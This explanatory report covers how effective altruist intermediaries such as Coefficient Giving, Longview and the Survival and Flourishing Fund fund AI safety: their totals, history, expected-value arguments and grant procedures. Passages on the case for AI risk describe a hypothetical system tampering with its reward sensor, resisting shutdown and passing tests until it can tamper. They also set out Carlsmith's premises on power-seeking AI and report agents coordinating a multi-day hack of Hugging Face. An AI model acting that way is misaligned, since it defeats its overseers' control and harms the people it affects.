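# How Effective Altruist Funders Choose and Justify Grants for AI Safety

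## Donors, intermediaries and the sums involved

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its early donors gave mainly to charities for the world's poorest people. Some later turned to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and came to see advanced AI as one of its main sources. Their money now pays for much of the research, training and policy work called AI safety.

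These donors seldom pick the recipients themselves. They rely on intermediaries, organisations that choose or recommend grants for them. Some intermediaries pool donations and make grants from the pool. Others only advise, and the donor or the donor's foundation makes the payment. The largest intermediary is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) serve other donors, using quite different methods. These four and a handful of smaller intermediaries moved roughly half a billion dollars in 2025, about 70% of it through Coefficient Giving.

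Their staff regularly use a few terms when they justify grants. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a funder expects a grant to lead to the intended result. The counterfactual impact of a grant is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, so a grant that another donor would have made anyway counts for little. The bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. Field-building means paying for training, fellowships, events and institutions so that more people work on a problem. The technology these funders worry about most is transformative AI. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, defines this as AI systems capable of driving changes at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution.

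### Who supplies the money

Most of the money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. His shares in Facebook and the software company Asana, both of which he co-founded, are the main source of their fortune. They give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no full-time staff and makes its grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. They plan to spend most or all of their fortune within their lifetimes.

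Coefficient Giving is a separate organisation with about 180 staff. According to Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the main reason for the separation was that the organisation had always hoped to work for many donors. For its first decade it served almost only one. Donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that these donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion total for all causes in 2025, so roughly four fifths still came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

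Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is the other big individual donor. He is the only funder named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The SFF is mainly a procedure for choosing grants. In 2025, a dozen part-time evaluators, whom the SFF calls recommenders, assessed the applications. A computer program combined their judgments, and Tallinn made some final adjustments and provided the money.

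Longview Philanthropy works mostly for wealthy people who have not yet settled on a strategy or who want expert advice on one. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* describes a tailored service for donors giving over $1 million a year, who can pay the recommended organisations directly or give to one of Longview's private funds. Donors with $100,000 can also access those funds, which include the Frontier AI Fund. People with less to give can donate to Longview's public Emerging Challenges Fund, which had about 2,000 donors at the time of the appeal *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. They can also give to the LTFF or to Manifund, an online platform for regranting, which means giving individuals a budget to grant largely on their own judgment.

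Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes plans for a possible influx of new philanthropic money. Pledges by staff of the AI company Anthropic are one likely source.

### How the funders came about

Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, and she and Moskovitz launched Good Ventures the same year. In September 2011, the partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures produced GiveWell Labs, a project for research on cost-effective philanthropy. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and began operating independently of GiveWell in 2017.

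Open Philanthropy took up AI safety in 2015, seven years before the launch of ChatGPT. In 2016 its staff put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. According to Berger and Oehlsen, there were few obvious things to fund. Staff were unsure whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for instance by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. So they funded academic research, new institutions and training. They gave grantees considerable freedom, and many of those grantees disagreed with each other about what the risks were.

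Smaller funders followed. The LTFF began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in 2018. In 2019 Ruairi Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz set up the Swiss nonprofit that is now Macroscopic Ventures. The SFF ran its first grant round the same year.

The SFF is the one funder with a public total for every round since it started, so its record shows how the money has grown. Adding up the rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives $2.0 million in 2019, $5.4 million in 2020, $19.4 million in 2021, $18.1 million in 2022 and $42.3 million in 2023. The last figure includes $9.6 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn asked the SFF to announce with its own. The two main rounds of 2024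 came to about $24 million, and the 2025 round to $34.9 million. That is a lot of growth, but it is bumpy, and it happened almost entirely before 2024. (The FTX Future Fund, which also paid for AI safety work, came and went within 2022.)

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and turned its programmes into funds that any large donor can join. The newest intermediary is Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026. It uses the SFF's allocation procedure to distribute money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and others, and plans four rounds a year. Its first recommendations are due on October 23, 2026.

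### Reading Coefficient Giving's totals

Two figures are available for what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025, and they are about $50 million apart.

The lower figure, $351 million for 2025, is Coefficient Giving's own and covers money committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building. On the same basis, the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025. It is unclear whether these totals include grants for policy work. The description leaves them out, but one example of expansion in the same announcement is a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. One of the two staff who recommended that grant was Luke Muehlhauser, who has long directed the governance and policy programme.

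The higher figure, about $400 million, is the sum of the 226 grants that Coefficient Giving lists publicly for 2025 under two of its funds. The Navigating Transformative AI fund made 184 of these grants, which were of all kinds, including policy. The Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund made the rest. It pays for work that covers several risks, and its grantees include the Centre for Effective Altruism and the video maker Kurzgesagt. Some of the $400 million therefore went to work that is AI safety only in a loose sense.

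The public list is also incomplete. Berger wrote in March 2025 that the grants database generally omitted money from donors other than Good Ventures. A year later Coefficient Giving reported more than 200 grants in 2025 for technical AI safety alone, which is more than its AI fund lists across all categories. So the $400 million figure both includes too much and leaves some grants out, and it is close to $351 million partly by luck. The organisation's own series is better for comparing years, because at least its definition stays the same.

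Funding for technical research has grown fastest, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The increase came after Berger conceded that earlier spending had been too slow. About a third of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 went to AI.

The jump to $1 billion is in commitments, many of which run for several years. The $68 million for Epoch AI covers three years, and Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two. If the staff are approving longer grants than they used to, the money grantees can spend each year is rising more slowly than the totals. The annual figures alone don't show how much more slowly.

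Coefficient Giving's expectations for its AI giving changed quickly. In March 2026 it warned that this giving might not increase dramatically that year, because its staff wanted to create new organisations, which takes far more of their time per dollar. By May its AI staff expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone, with more from dozens of other donors, according to their recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The later claim of being on track for over $1 billion is defined by kinds of work and is not limited to one donor, so it agrees only roughly with the May forecast.

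### The funders side by side

The table gives the best available figure for each funder. Many are estimates, and only Coefficient Giving and the SFF publish annual totals in any detail. Average grant size is total dollars divided by the number of grants.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff (AI work, where separable) | Typical grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M (own figure); about $400M (public grants) | over $1B | about 70, some 30 of them working on grants | $1.8M on average |
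| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M, perhaps for all causes | about $350M, extrapolated | about 13, six of them grantmakers | $0.6M on average (Frontier AI Fund) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9M, about $29M of it for AI | $20–40M, all causes | 7 or 8, plus part-time recommenders | $390,000 on average |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30M | up to $100M, investments and animal welfare included | 8 to 14 | $100,000 to $15M |
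| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $10M a year raised; payments unreported | no figure | 1 | no figure |
| Manifund | $6M | about $6M | 1 | $26,000 on average |
| Long-Term Future Fund | unreported; about $6M a year historically | about $3M | about 1, all part-time | $5,000 to $200,000 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | about $20M in the first round | 2 | no grants yet |
| BlueDot Impact | none | about $4M | 1 | no figure |
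| *For scale, not EA in origin:* | | | | |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250M | 2 | no figure |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | about $20M | 2 | $370,000 on average |

The Longview row is the least certain of the large ones. Longview's published total for AI since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. The estimate for 2026 doubles that half-year's rise, but a few very large gifts could have produced most of it. If all $60 million in the 2025 figure had gone to AI, less than $30 million would remain for the previous seven years. That is possible, but Longview also employs four grantmakers for nuclear weapons, and the $60 million may well include their work. Longview's grant size is better supported, though only for one of its channels. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, that fund paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first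 nine months.

The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* gives a figure of $30 million for 2025, which counts only grants. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a profile on a jobs site, gives a figure of up to $100 million, but this combines grants with investments and includes work on animal welfare and risks from fanatical ideologies. The difference between the two figures is therefore not quite a tripling of Macroscopic's AI grants.

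The SFF's estimated range for 2026 includes up to $12 million for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, which leaves $14–28 million for the main round. Its estimates have tended to be too low. For 2025, it expected to recommend $10–20 million but recommended $34.3 million. About $9.7 million of that was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. Individual recommendations ranged from $15,950 for the Millennium Project to just over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

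The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences did not grow out of effective altruism. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, and its "AI resilience" programme covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The $250 million figure is an outside estimate, based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds academic science, and AI safety is a small part of that funding. The table leaves out minor channels such as Founders Pledge, an advisory charity for entrepreneurs, whose AI grants include $500,000 to a team at the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

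Adding up the columns counts some dollars twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, a training organisation that now also makes small grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and any LTFF money that goes into Lightcone Commons will appear in both rows. Intermediaries also cover each other's running costs. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended about $3.3 million for Longview's, which helped to move other people's donations but was not itself passed on.

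Manifund and the Tactical Opportunities Fund account for about $16 million of the roughly $500–550 million that the EA-derived funders moved in 2025, so even if all of that money was also counted elsewhere, removing it would lower the total by only about 3%. Double counting could be larger where Coefficient Giving and Longview advise the same donor, but readers can't check this from the published totals. Coefficient Giving's share of the 2025 total is 70% based on its own figure and 73% based on the count of public grants.

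## Why a dollar should go to AI risk at all

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016 because of an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation at the time. He thought that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years and cause a global catastrophe, that few people were trying to prevent one, and that more money would help. These claims match the three tests Open Philanthropy used to choose causes: importance (how large a problem is), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (how far more money would help). Karnofsky had doubts about all three. He recommended the cause anyway under a policy he called hits-based giving, which means making grants that will mostly fail, because a few large successes should make up for the rest.

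### Karnofsky's argument in 2016

Karnofsky made his main case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10%. He called that estimate only moderately robust, but considered a figure of 1% or more highly robust. Both numbers refer to the arrival of the technology, whether its effects are good or bad, and he gave no number for the chance of a catastrophe.

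He worried about two kinds of risk, misuse and accidents. In a case of misuse, terrorists or authoritarian governments would get hold of very powerful technologies that AI had helped develop. In an accident, an AI system would pursue a goal its designers had not intended. His example of an accident involved reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it the most reward. A system that plays an Atari game learns to raise its score. A far more capable system acting in the real world could earn more by tampering with the sensor that records its reward, and by stopping anyone from switching it off. It might pass every test beforehand because it did not yet have the knowledge or access to tamper.

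Karnofsky's impression was that such accidents were not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. He still thought AI was an outlier in importance because he judged by expected value, which weights the size of each possible outcome by its probability. He could think of nothing else as likely to change the world as much in the same period, with so wide a gap between the best and worst results.

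The claim that the field was neglected was easier to check. In 2016 a few organisations focused on these risks, most of them with ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning. Elon Musk had supplied most of the money for a three-year grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, but he had since turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He thought this could change, since several well-funded AI laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks and might end up doing everything worth doing.

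Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and by then its methods might be so different that research from 2016 would be useless. He changed his mind for two reasons. If there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, the methods of 2016 might still be in use in the scenario he cared about most. He had also talked to researchers and found problems they could start on at once, such as making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions or having them infer people's values from behaviour. Even if this research produced nothing useful, it would bring more people into the field.

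The case for tractability is hard to refute because a grant that produces no useful research still counts as some progress if it produces a researcher. But a larger field only helps if its members eventually lower the risk. Karnofsky had no estimate of how much they would, only historical precedents for philanthropists growing a field and his own judgment.

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why he was willing to act on so little evidence. He considered a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths and another with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, and otherwise no effect, equally good because their expected value is the same. He modeled his approach on bets like the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution. He also thought that asking for strong evidence would defeat the purpose, because good evidence is expensive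 and so mostly exists where others have already spent a lot of money. He accepted that outsiders would often see a hits-based funder as overconfident and underinformed, and that they would sometimes be right.

Before committing, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. This is weak evidence, though, because most of the 25 had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk.

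### Cotra's forecast and Carlsmith's chain of premises

Open Philanthropy later tried to strengthen the first half of this argument. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the organization asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to work out when human-level AI would arrive. She finished a draft in 2020.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system using 2020 methods. Nobody knew this, so she used several reference points from biology, including the computing power of a human brain and, at the extreme, all the computation that animals' brains have performed over the course of evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she spread 90% of the probability over these reference points and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then projected how much computation developers would have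 in each future year as companies spent more, chips got cheaper and better algorithms got more out of each chip. In her model, the chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that the available computation exceeds the requirement by then.

Cotra's median forecast was the early 2050s. By February 2026 that looked far too late, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* went through her inputs to find out why. She had been right that progress would come mostly from more computation, and nearly right about spending and chip prices. But her inputs implied that effective computation, which accounts for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years.

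Most of the error is in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She assumed that progress towards a transformative system would be slower, because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built, so she estimated about 30%. The later estimate for frontier models is 200%. Cotra wrote in the draft that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

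Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research, gave a date of 2043. With growth rates measured since 2020, it gives 2030. That date also calls for some caution, since it comes from the same kind of model and has not yet been tested.

The error is at least in the direction that helps Karnofsky's argument. His 20-year period ends in 2036, and Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

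But Cotra's forecast may have hurt Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. The post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses the organisation of letting badly reasoned timelines determine its funding, with the forecast as the main example. Cotra had warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were still changing and did not yet reflect the organisation's view. Open Philanthropy had also been funding AI safety for five years by then, based on a 10% chance. Berger later admitted that the organisation had spent too slowly, which fits the accusation, but he could have said the same if Cotra had never written a forecast.

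Karnofsky did not put a number on how likely the catastrophe is. Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which breaks the argument into premises and assigns a probability to each. The first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy, engineering and persuasion. Later premises are that such systems will have goals their designers did not intend and will seek power to achieve them. The last ones are that this power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

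Each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold, so multiplying them gives the overall risk. Readers can then see which step they disagree with. But small disagreements compound. In a chain of five premises, two people can both think every step is more likely than not, yet the one who gives each step 80% ends up at 33% overall and the one who gives each step 60% ends up at 8%.

AI progress has affected some links in the argument more than others. Systems have become much more capable, which supports the opening premise. The middle links were almost purely theoretical in 2016, when Karnofsky wrote that the risks did not apply to the systems that existed then. In 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the company Hugging Face that lasted several days, according to Coefficient Giving's description of one grantee's work. So AI agents can now do serious, coordinated harm. That is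 still far less than permanently disempowering humanity, and no incident so far helps much in estimating the probability of that outcome.

Open Philanthropy also invited outsiders to challenge its views in an essay competition, the AI Worldviews Contest, and named the winners in 2023. The FTX Future Fund had announced a similar prize the year before. A contest can bring in good objections, but it does not itself produce an estimate.

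Carlsmith explicitly did not address what anyone could do to lower the risk, or how that would compare with work on other problems. Cotra's forecast is about dates. The research therefore addressed the importance of the problem, while assessments of tractability, the test Karnofsky had worried about most, still rested on judgment.

### What a life costs

As a rough calculation, suppose that $1 billion, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the effect is a tenth as large, each life costs $12,500. If the money has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit is four fifths smaller than in the first case, and each life costs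 $6,250.

For comparison, Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)* cites GiveWell's estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of one year of life for about $100. The last column below assumes that the average person alive has 40 years left.

| Effect of $1 billion on extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points lower | 800,000 | $1,250 | $31 |
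| 0.001 points lower | 80,000 | $12,500 | $313 |
| 60% chance of 0.01 points lower, 40% chance of 0.01 points higher | 160,000 | $6,250 | $156 |

AI safety beats malaria nets in the top row and loses in the other two. They tie at an effect of about 0.003 points per billion dollars. The malaria figure is ten years old, but updating it would only change the effect at which they tie. The important input is the 0.01, which nobody has measured.

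It is hard to see how anyone could show that spending on AI safety had cut the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, that would be only a thousandth of it, but the small size of the reduction isn't evidence that the spending achieved it. Extinction can happen at most once, and whether or not it happens, the outcome can't reveal a change of one in 10,000 in its probability.

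Many effective altruists would also count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. If there could be trillions of them, the cost per life falls to almost nothing, and AI safety grants would beat malaria nets even with a far smaller effect. But counting future people multiplies the harm from a bad grant as well as the benefit from a good one, so the size of the effect matters less and whether it is good or bad matters more. In the last row of the table, raising the chance of harm from 40% to 50% reduces the value of the whole billion to zero, however many people the calculation includes.

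### Objections and replies

Critics often complain that reasoning of this kind lets a tiny probability of an enormous outcome justify anything. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a reward so vast that, by expected value, the victim should hand over his wallet however implausible the promise. Karnofsky replied partly that his probabilities weren't tiny. He also rejected the reasoning itself. Some people argue that the far future should take priority even if the arguments for this are 99% likely to be wrong, because the stakes are so high if they are right. Karnofsky thought this left them no realistic way to change their minds.

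The calculation above doesn't depend on counting future people, so it avoids the more exotic versions of the objection. But a donor's own effect is still tiny, at one in 10,000 for $1 billion. Someone who buys a million dollars' worth of malaria nets can be fairly sure that some children will live because of it, since the chances average out over thousands of families. Extinction is a single event, so the chances don't average out, and a donor to AI safety will almost certainly make no difference to whether it happens. This is no objection for someone who cares only about expected value, but it is close to decisive for someone who wants a reasonable chance of having helped anyone, and better forecasts won't settle the disagreement between them.

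A more practical problem is that funders get little feedback. If no catastrophe happens, they may not know whether their grants prevented one or there was never any danger. Karnofsky conceded this problem for global catastrophic risks in general, and in 2016 he thought his organisation's work on AI would more likely than not have no impact.

Daniel Dewey, who had joined Open Philanthropy to work on AI risk, suggested in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* tracking the growth of the field. He said growth might not be the right strategy, but it gave the staff something to measure. Coefficient Giving now also asks the staff who investigate grants to forecast each grant's chances of success, and it tracks how the forecasts turn out. This can show whether a grantee published its research or hired its team, but not whether the research made anyone safer.

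Hits-based giving makes the problem worse, because the theory predicts a long run of failures. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study of how often such grants succeed and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. The study would fill a gap, because Karnofsky picked his examples, the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill, for their success. They show that hits exist, but not how many similar bets failed.

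The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more careful than the original. The organisation's staff suspect that their models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and they accept that this can be a reason to choose a safer grant. They list three successes: protein design, housing reform and cage-free campaigns for hens. They also admit disappointments in malaria research, pandemic policy and general science. None of these examples is an AI safety grant, although the organisation has made such grants since 2015.

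Neglectedness is the part of the argument that has changed most. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year, over a decade or so, could fund the best opportunities in a field like AI risk. Beyond that, he guessed, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. At that rate, an extra dollar does about an eighth as much good at $1 billion a year as at $50 million, so a life that cost $1,250 to save at the smaller budget would cost about $10,000 at the larger one. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* therefore concluded that money beyond the first tens of millions a year should go to another cause.

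The funders' best reply is that the curve has moved. There are far more researchers and organisations to fund than in 2016, experiments on large models need expensive computing power, and the technology is much closer. Coefficient Giving's staff say that they keep finding projects they are excited about while turning down good ones. This is plausible, but the same staff decide which projects are good enough. Karnofsky's guess was only an intuition, and the funders have not published a newer curve.

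The theory is weakest against the objection that grants could do harm. Karnofsky himself wrote that it would be easy to do harm in this field. Publicity about the risks could lead to exaggerated news coverage and then to premature regulation, and it could turn AI researchers against the subject. Funding research without the support of leading scientists could discredit it. Critics have since charged that funders helped the companies that build dangerous systems, usually citing Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

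Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital, but a venture capitalist loses at most the money invested, so ten failures and one huge success make a good portfolio. A grant can leave the world worse off than if the donor had kept the money. A 90% chance of failure is tolerable if failure means that nothing happens, but even a 40% chance wipes out most of the value if failure means a higher risk of extinction. As a safeguard, Coefficient Giving imagines the worst plausible result of each grant and asks whether it is acceptable. That should catch an obviously reckless project, but it is less useful for something like AI regulation, where informed people disagree about which outcome is the bad one.

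### Dividing the money between worldviews

Open Philanthropy based only part of its giving on this argument. It practised worldview diversification, which means dividing money between several sets of debatable beliefs about what matters and how giving does good. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* currently lists four: one centred on global health and wellbeing, one on global catastrophic risks, one on scientific and technological progress, and one that gives moral weight to animals.

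The mathematical case for spreading money across worldviews depends on diminishing returns. Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Suppose that one share of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview and 5 in the best one, and that ten times the money does only twice the good. Putting all ten shares into the best worldview then yields 10 units. Giving each worldview one share yields 5 + 9 = 14, so even a donor who cares only about the total does better by spreading the money.

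The result depends on how much better the best worldview is. If it is nine times as good as the others, the two strategies tie at 18 units, and beyond that the donor should concentrate. Karnofsky acknowledged that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably defeat the argument, and such differences are common in his own examples. He calculated that campaigns for caged hens did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's, and no good if chickens don't matter. An effective altruist who counts trillions of future people will find a similar gap in favour of AI safety.

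Coefficient Giving now relies more on a philosophical reply. Its staff think there may be no common scale for comparing a hen's suffering, a child's life and the survival of civilisation, so they divide money mainly according to how credible they find each worldview as a whole. They admit that this position is controversial and that it means failing to maximise good by any single standard.

Karnofsky also argued from fairness. If people with different values had to agree on how to use a fortune before knowing which of them would receive it, they would probably agree that the recipient should give some of it to the others' causes. If returns diminish as he supposed, the recipient's own cause would lose only about half of what it might have achieved, and the others' causes would gain a great deal.

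The AI safety budget therefore depends on how plausible the leadership finds the whole outlook behind it, rather than on whether AI safety looks more cost-effective than malaria nets in a table like the one above. This protects AI safety if the estimate of its cost per life is pessimistic, and protects the other causes if the estimate is optimistic.

Diversification also helps a little with the lack of feedback. If a funder backs ten unrelated causes, each with a 10% chance of a hit, it has a 65% chance of at least one, so failure in all ten would be a warning about its judgment. But diversifying within AI safety offers little protection, because the grants share the same premises and will tend to fail together if those are mistaken.

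### The case for spending faster in 2026

A funder that accepts all this still has to decide when to spend. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, asked how good a grant has to be to make now if the donor could keep the money for a better one later. At the time, he was mostly investing senior staff time in AI safety because he saw few grants that were ready to make.

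In 2026 Coefficient Giving argued for a shorter wait. Its head of AI and biosecurity grants wrote that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. She said she had changed her mind because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the leading AI companies' revenue growth, and her own daily use of AI. If she is right, money held back for the 2030s may come too late to affect anything.

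The other reason is the new philanthropic money that may soon enter the field. An organisation needs time to hire people, train them and make plans before it can absorb a large donation, so a dollar that arrives now is worth more to it than a dollar in two years. Coefficient Giving wants strong organisations to be in place before the new donors appear. Its largest AI safety grant so far is the $160 million it has approved for Resolution, a new group led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A programme called Project Tailwind looks for people who might found other organisations.

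These two reasons are in tension. If transformative AI is two years away, an organisation that needs two years to grow will be ready just as its chance to help runs out. In 2016 Karnofsky called a 20-year horizon urgent because philanthropy tends to work slowly, by supporting institutions as they develop. A horizon of a few years weakens that part of his case and favours work that existing teams can finish soon. Coefficient Giving responds by having one team plan for transformative AI within a few years while the others hedge across different dates.

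Forecasters who take short timelines seriously still disagree about how short they are. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that progress in 2026 will be a good deal faster than in 2025. But Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 6%. Redwood is one of Coefficient Giving's larger grantees, so it has no obvious reason to play down the urgency.

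Cotra's forecast was probably decades too late, and current forecasts could be too early. If funders wait and transformative AI comes soon, their remaining money may be useless for reducing the risk. If they hurry and it comes late, they will have paid for some weaker projects and built organisations that need large renewals every few years. Hurrying too much is easier to recover from than waiting too long, provided that the hurried grants do not themselves raise the risk.

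## Grants chosen by staff: Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it had changed how it approves grants so that it could spend faster. A typical grant for AI safety or biosecurity now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures also rely on their staff to find projects to fund, though Longview often has to persuade a donor as well.

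### How Coefficient Giving finds its grants

Coefficient Giving's staff initiate most of its grants instead of responding to applications. A program officer specialises in one field and gets to know its researchers, organisations and other funders. Toner, who managed the grantmaking process in the early years, wrote in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that program officers at the time heard about some projects from their contacts, looked for others, and decided for themselves which to pursue.

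They especially liked to fund unusually able people or groups who were short of money. If the people impressed them enough, they didn't worry much about whether the idea looked good. They also liked to fund organisations that a field plainly needed but lacked. Neither kind of grant required a track record or hard evidence. Both preferences were still visible in 2026, when Coefficient Giving gave large sums to two new organisations led by eminent researchers.

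Outsiders can also apply in some areas. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals on a list of technical topics and offered about $40 million over five months. Applicants could ask for anything from fees for using a company's model to money to start a research organisation. Ohio State's *Event Recap*, a summary of funding opportunities for university researchers, reports that two of the AI programmes take applications all year. One pays for training, events and similar projects, and aims to decide within three months.

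The founders of a public database of projects seeking money argue in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that the big funders are best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks, which tends to leave out smaller projects and independent researchers. The founders have a product to promote, but their complaint fits Toner's account, because program officers who rely on contacts will mostly meet people those contacts know.

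### From the first call to the payment

Open Philanthropy published a description of its usual procedure before the recent changes. The investigator, often the program officer, began with a call of about an hour. The applicant might later supply a few pages about the project, but the investigator wrote the case for the grant. A typical investigation took one to three months and two to ten hours of the applicant's time. It could take a week or less if the grant was small or urgent or the staff knew the organisation well, and more than six months if the grant was large or complicated.

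Investigators started with basic questions, such as what different amounts of money would achieve, who else might fund the work and what could go wrong. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) gave program officers a longer list, covering the grantee's leadership, the grant's length and cost-effectiveness, the investigator's reservations, and predictions of how the grant would turn out. Levine also described asking applicants what they would do with twice as much money. Most had never thought about it because they asked for what they believed they could get. Their answers often led to a much better grant.

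The investigator also had to judge whether the grant was above the bar. For AI safety, this means whether the staff find the project more promising than the others they could support.

An investigator needed senior staff's agreement before expressing "strong interest" to an applicant, so that nobody would spend weeks on a proposal that senior staff were going to refuse. After the investigation, senior staff read a write-up, discussed it with the investigator and decided whether to approve the grant, often within a week or two. In Toner's time, another colleague sometimes also questioned the investigator closely, but had no veto.

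Senior staff did not have to agree with every grant. Under the 50/40/10 rule, which Toner added to her account in 2017, they had to understand and support at least 50% of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to 40% more, they only had to be able to easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more about it. The officer could spend the last 10% on grants that met neither standard, after basic checks for risks to the organisation.

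Coefficient Giving's *Projects, People and Processes* explains the reason for this freedom. If a senior person judges every project, the final say goes to someone who knows much less than the program officer, who in turn knows much less than the grantee. Toner similarly argued that each extra person who has to understand a case limits how much specialist knowledge it can rest on.

Legally, the organisation could only recommend a grant. Good Ventures or another funding partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, then did its own legal checks and paid. The partners made over 99.5% of more than 3,500 recommended grants, and grantees cancelled most of the rest. The partners were clearly not reassessing the grants' merits at this stage. In 2023 the median wait for payment was 25 days for an American nonprofit and 52 days for a university.

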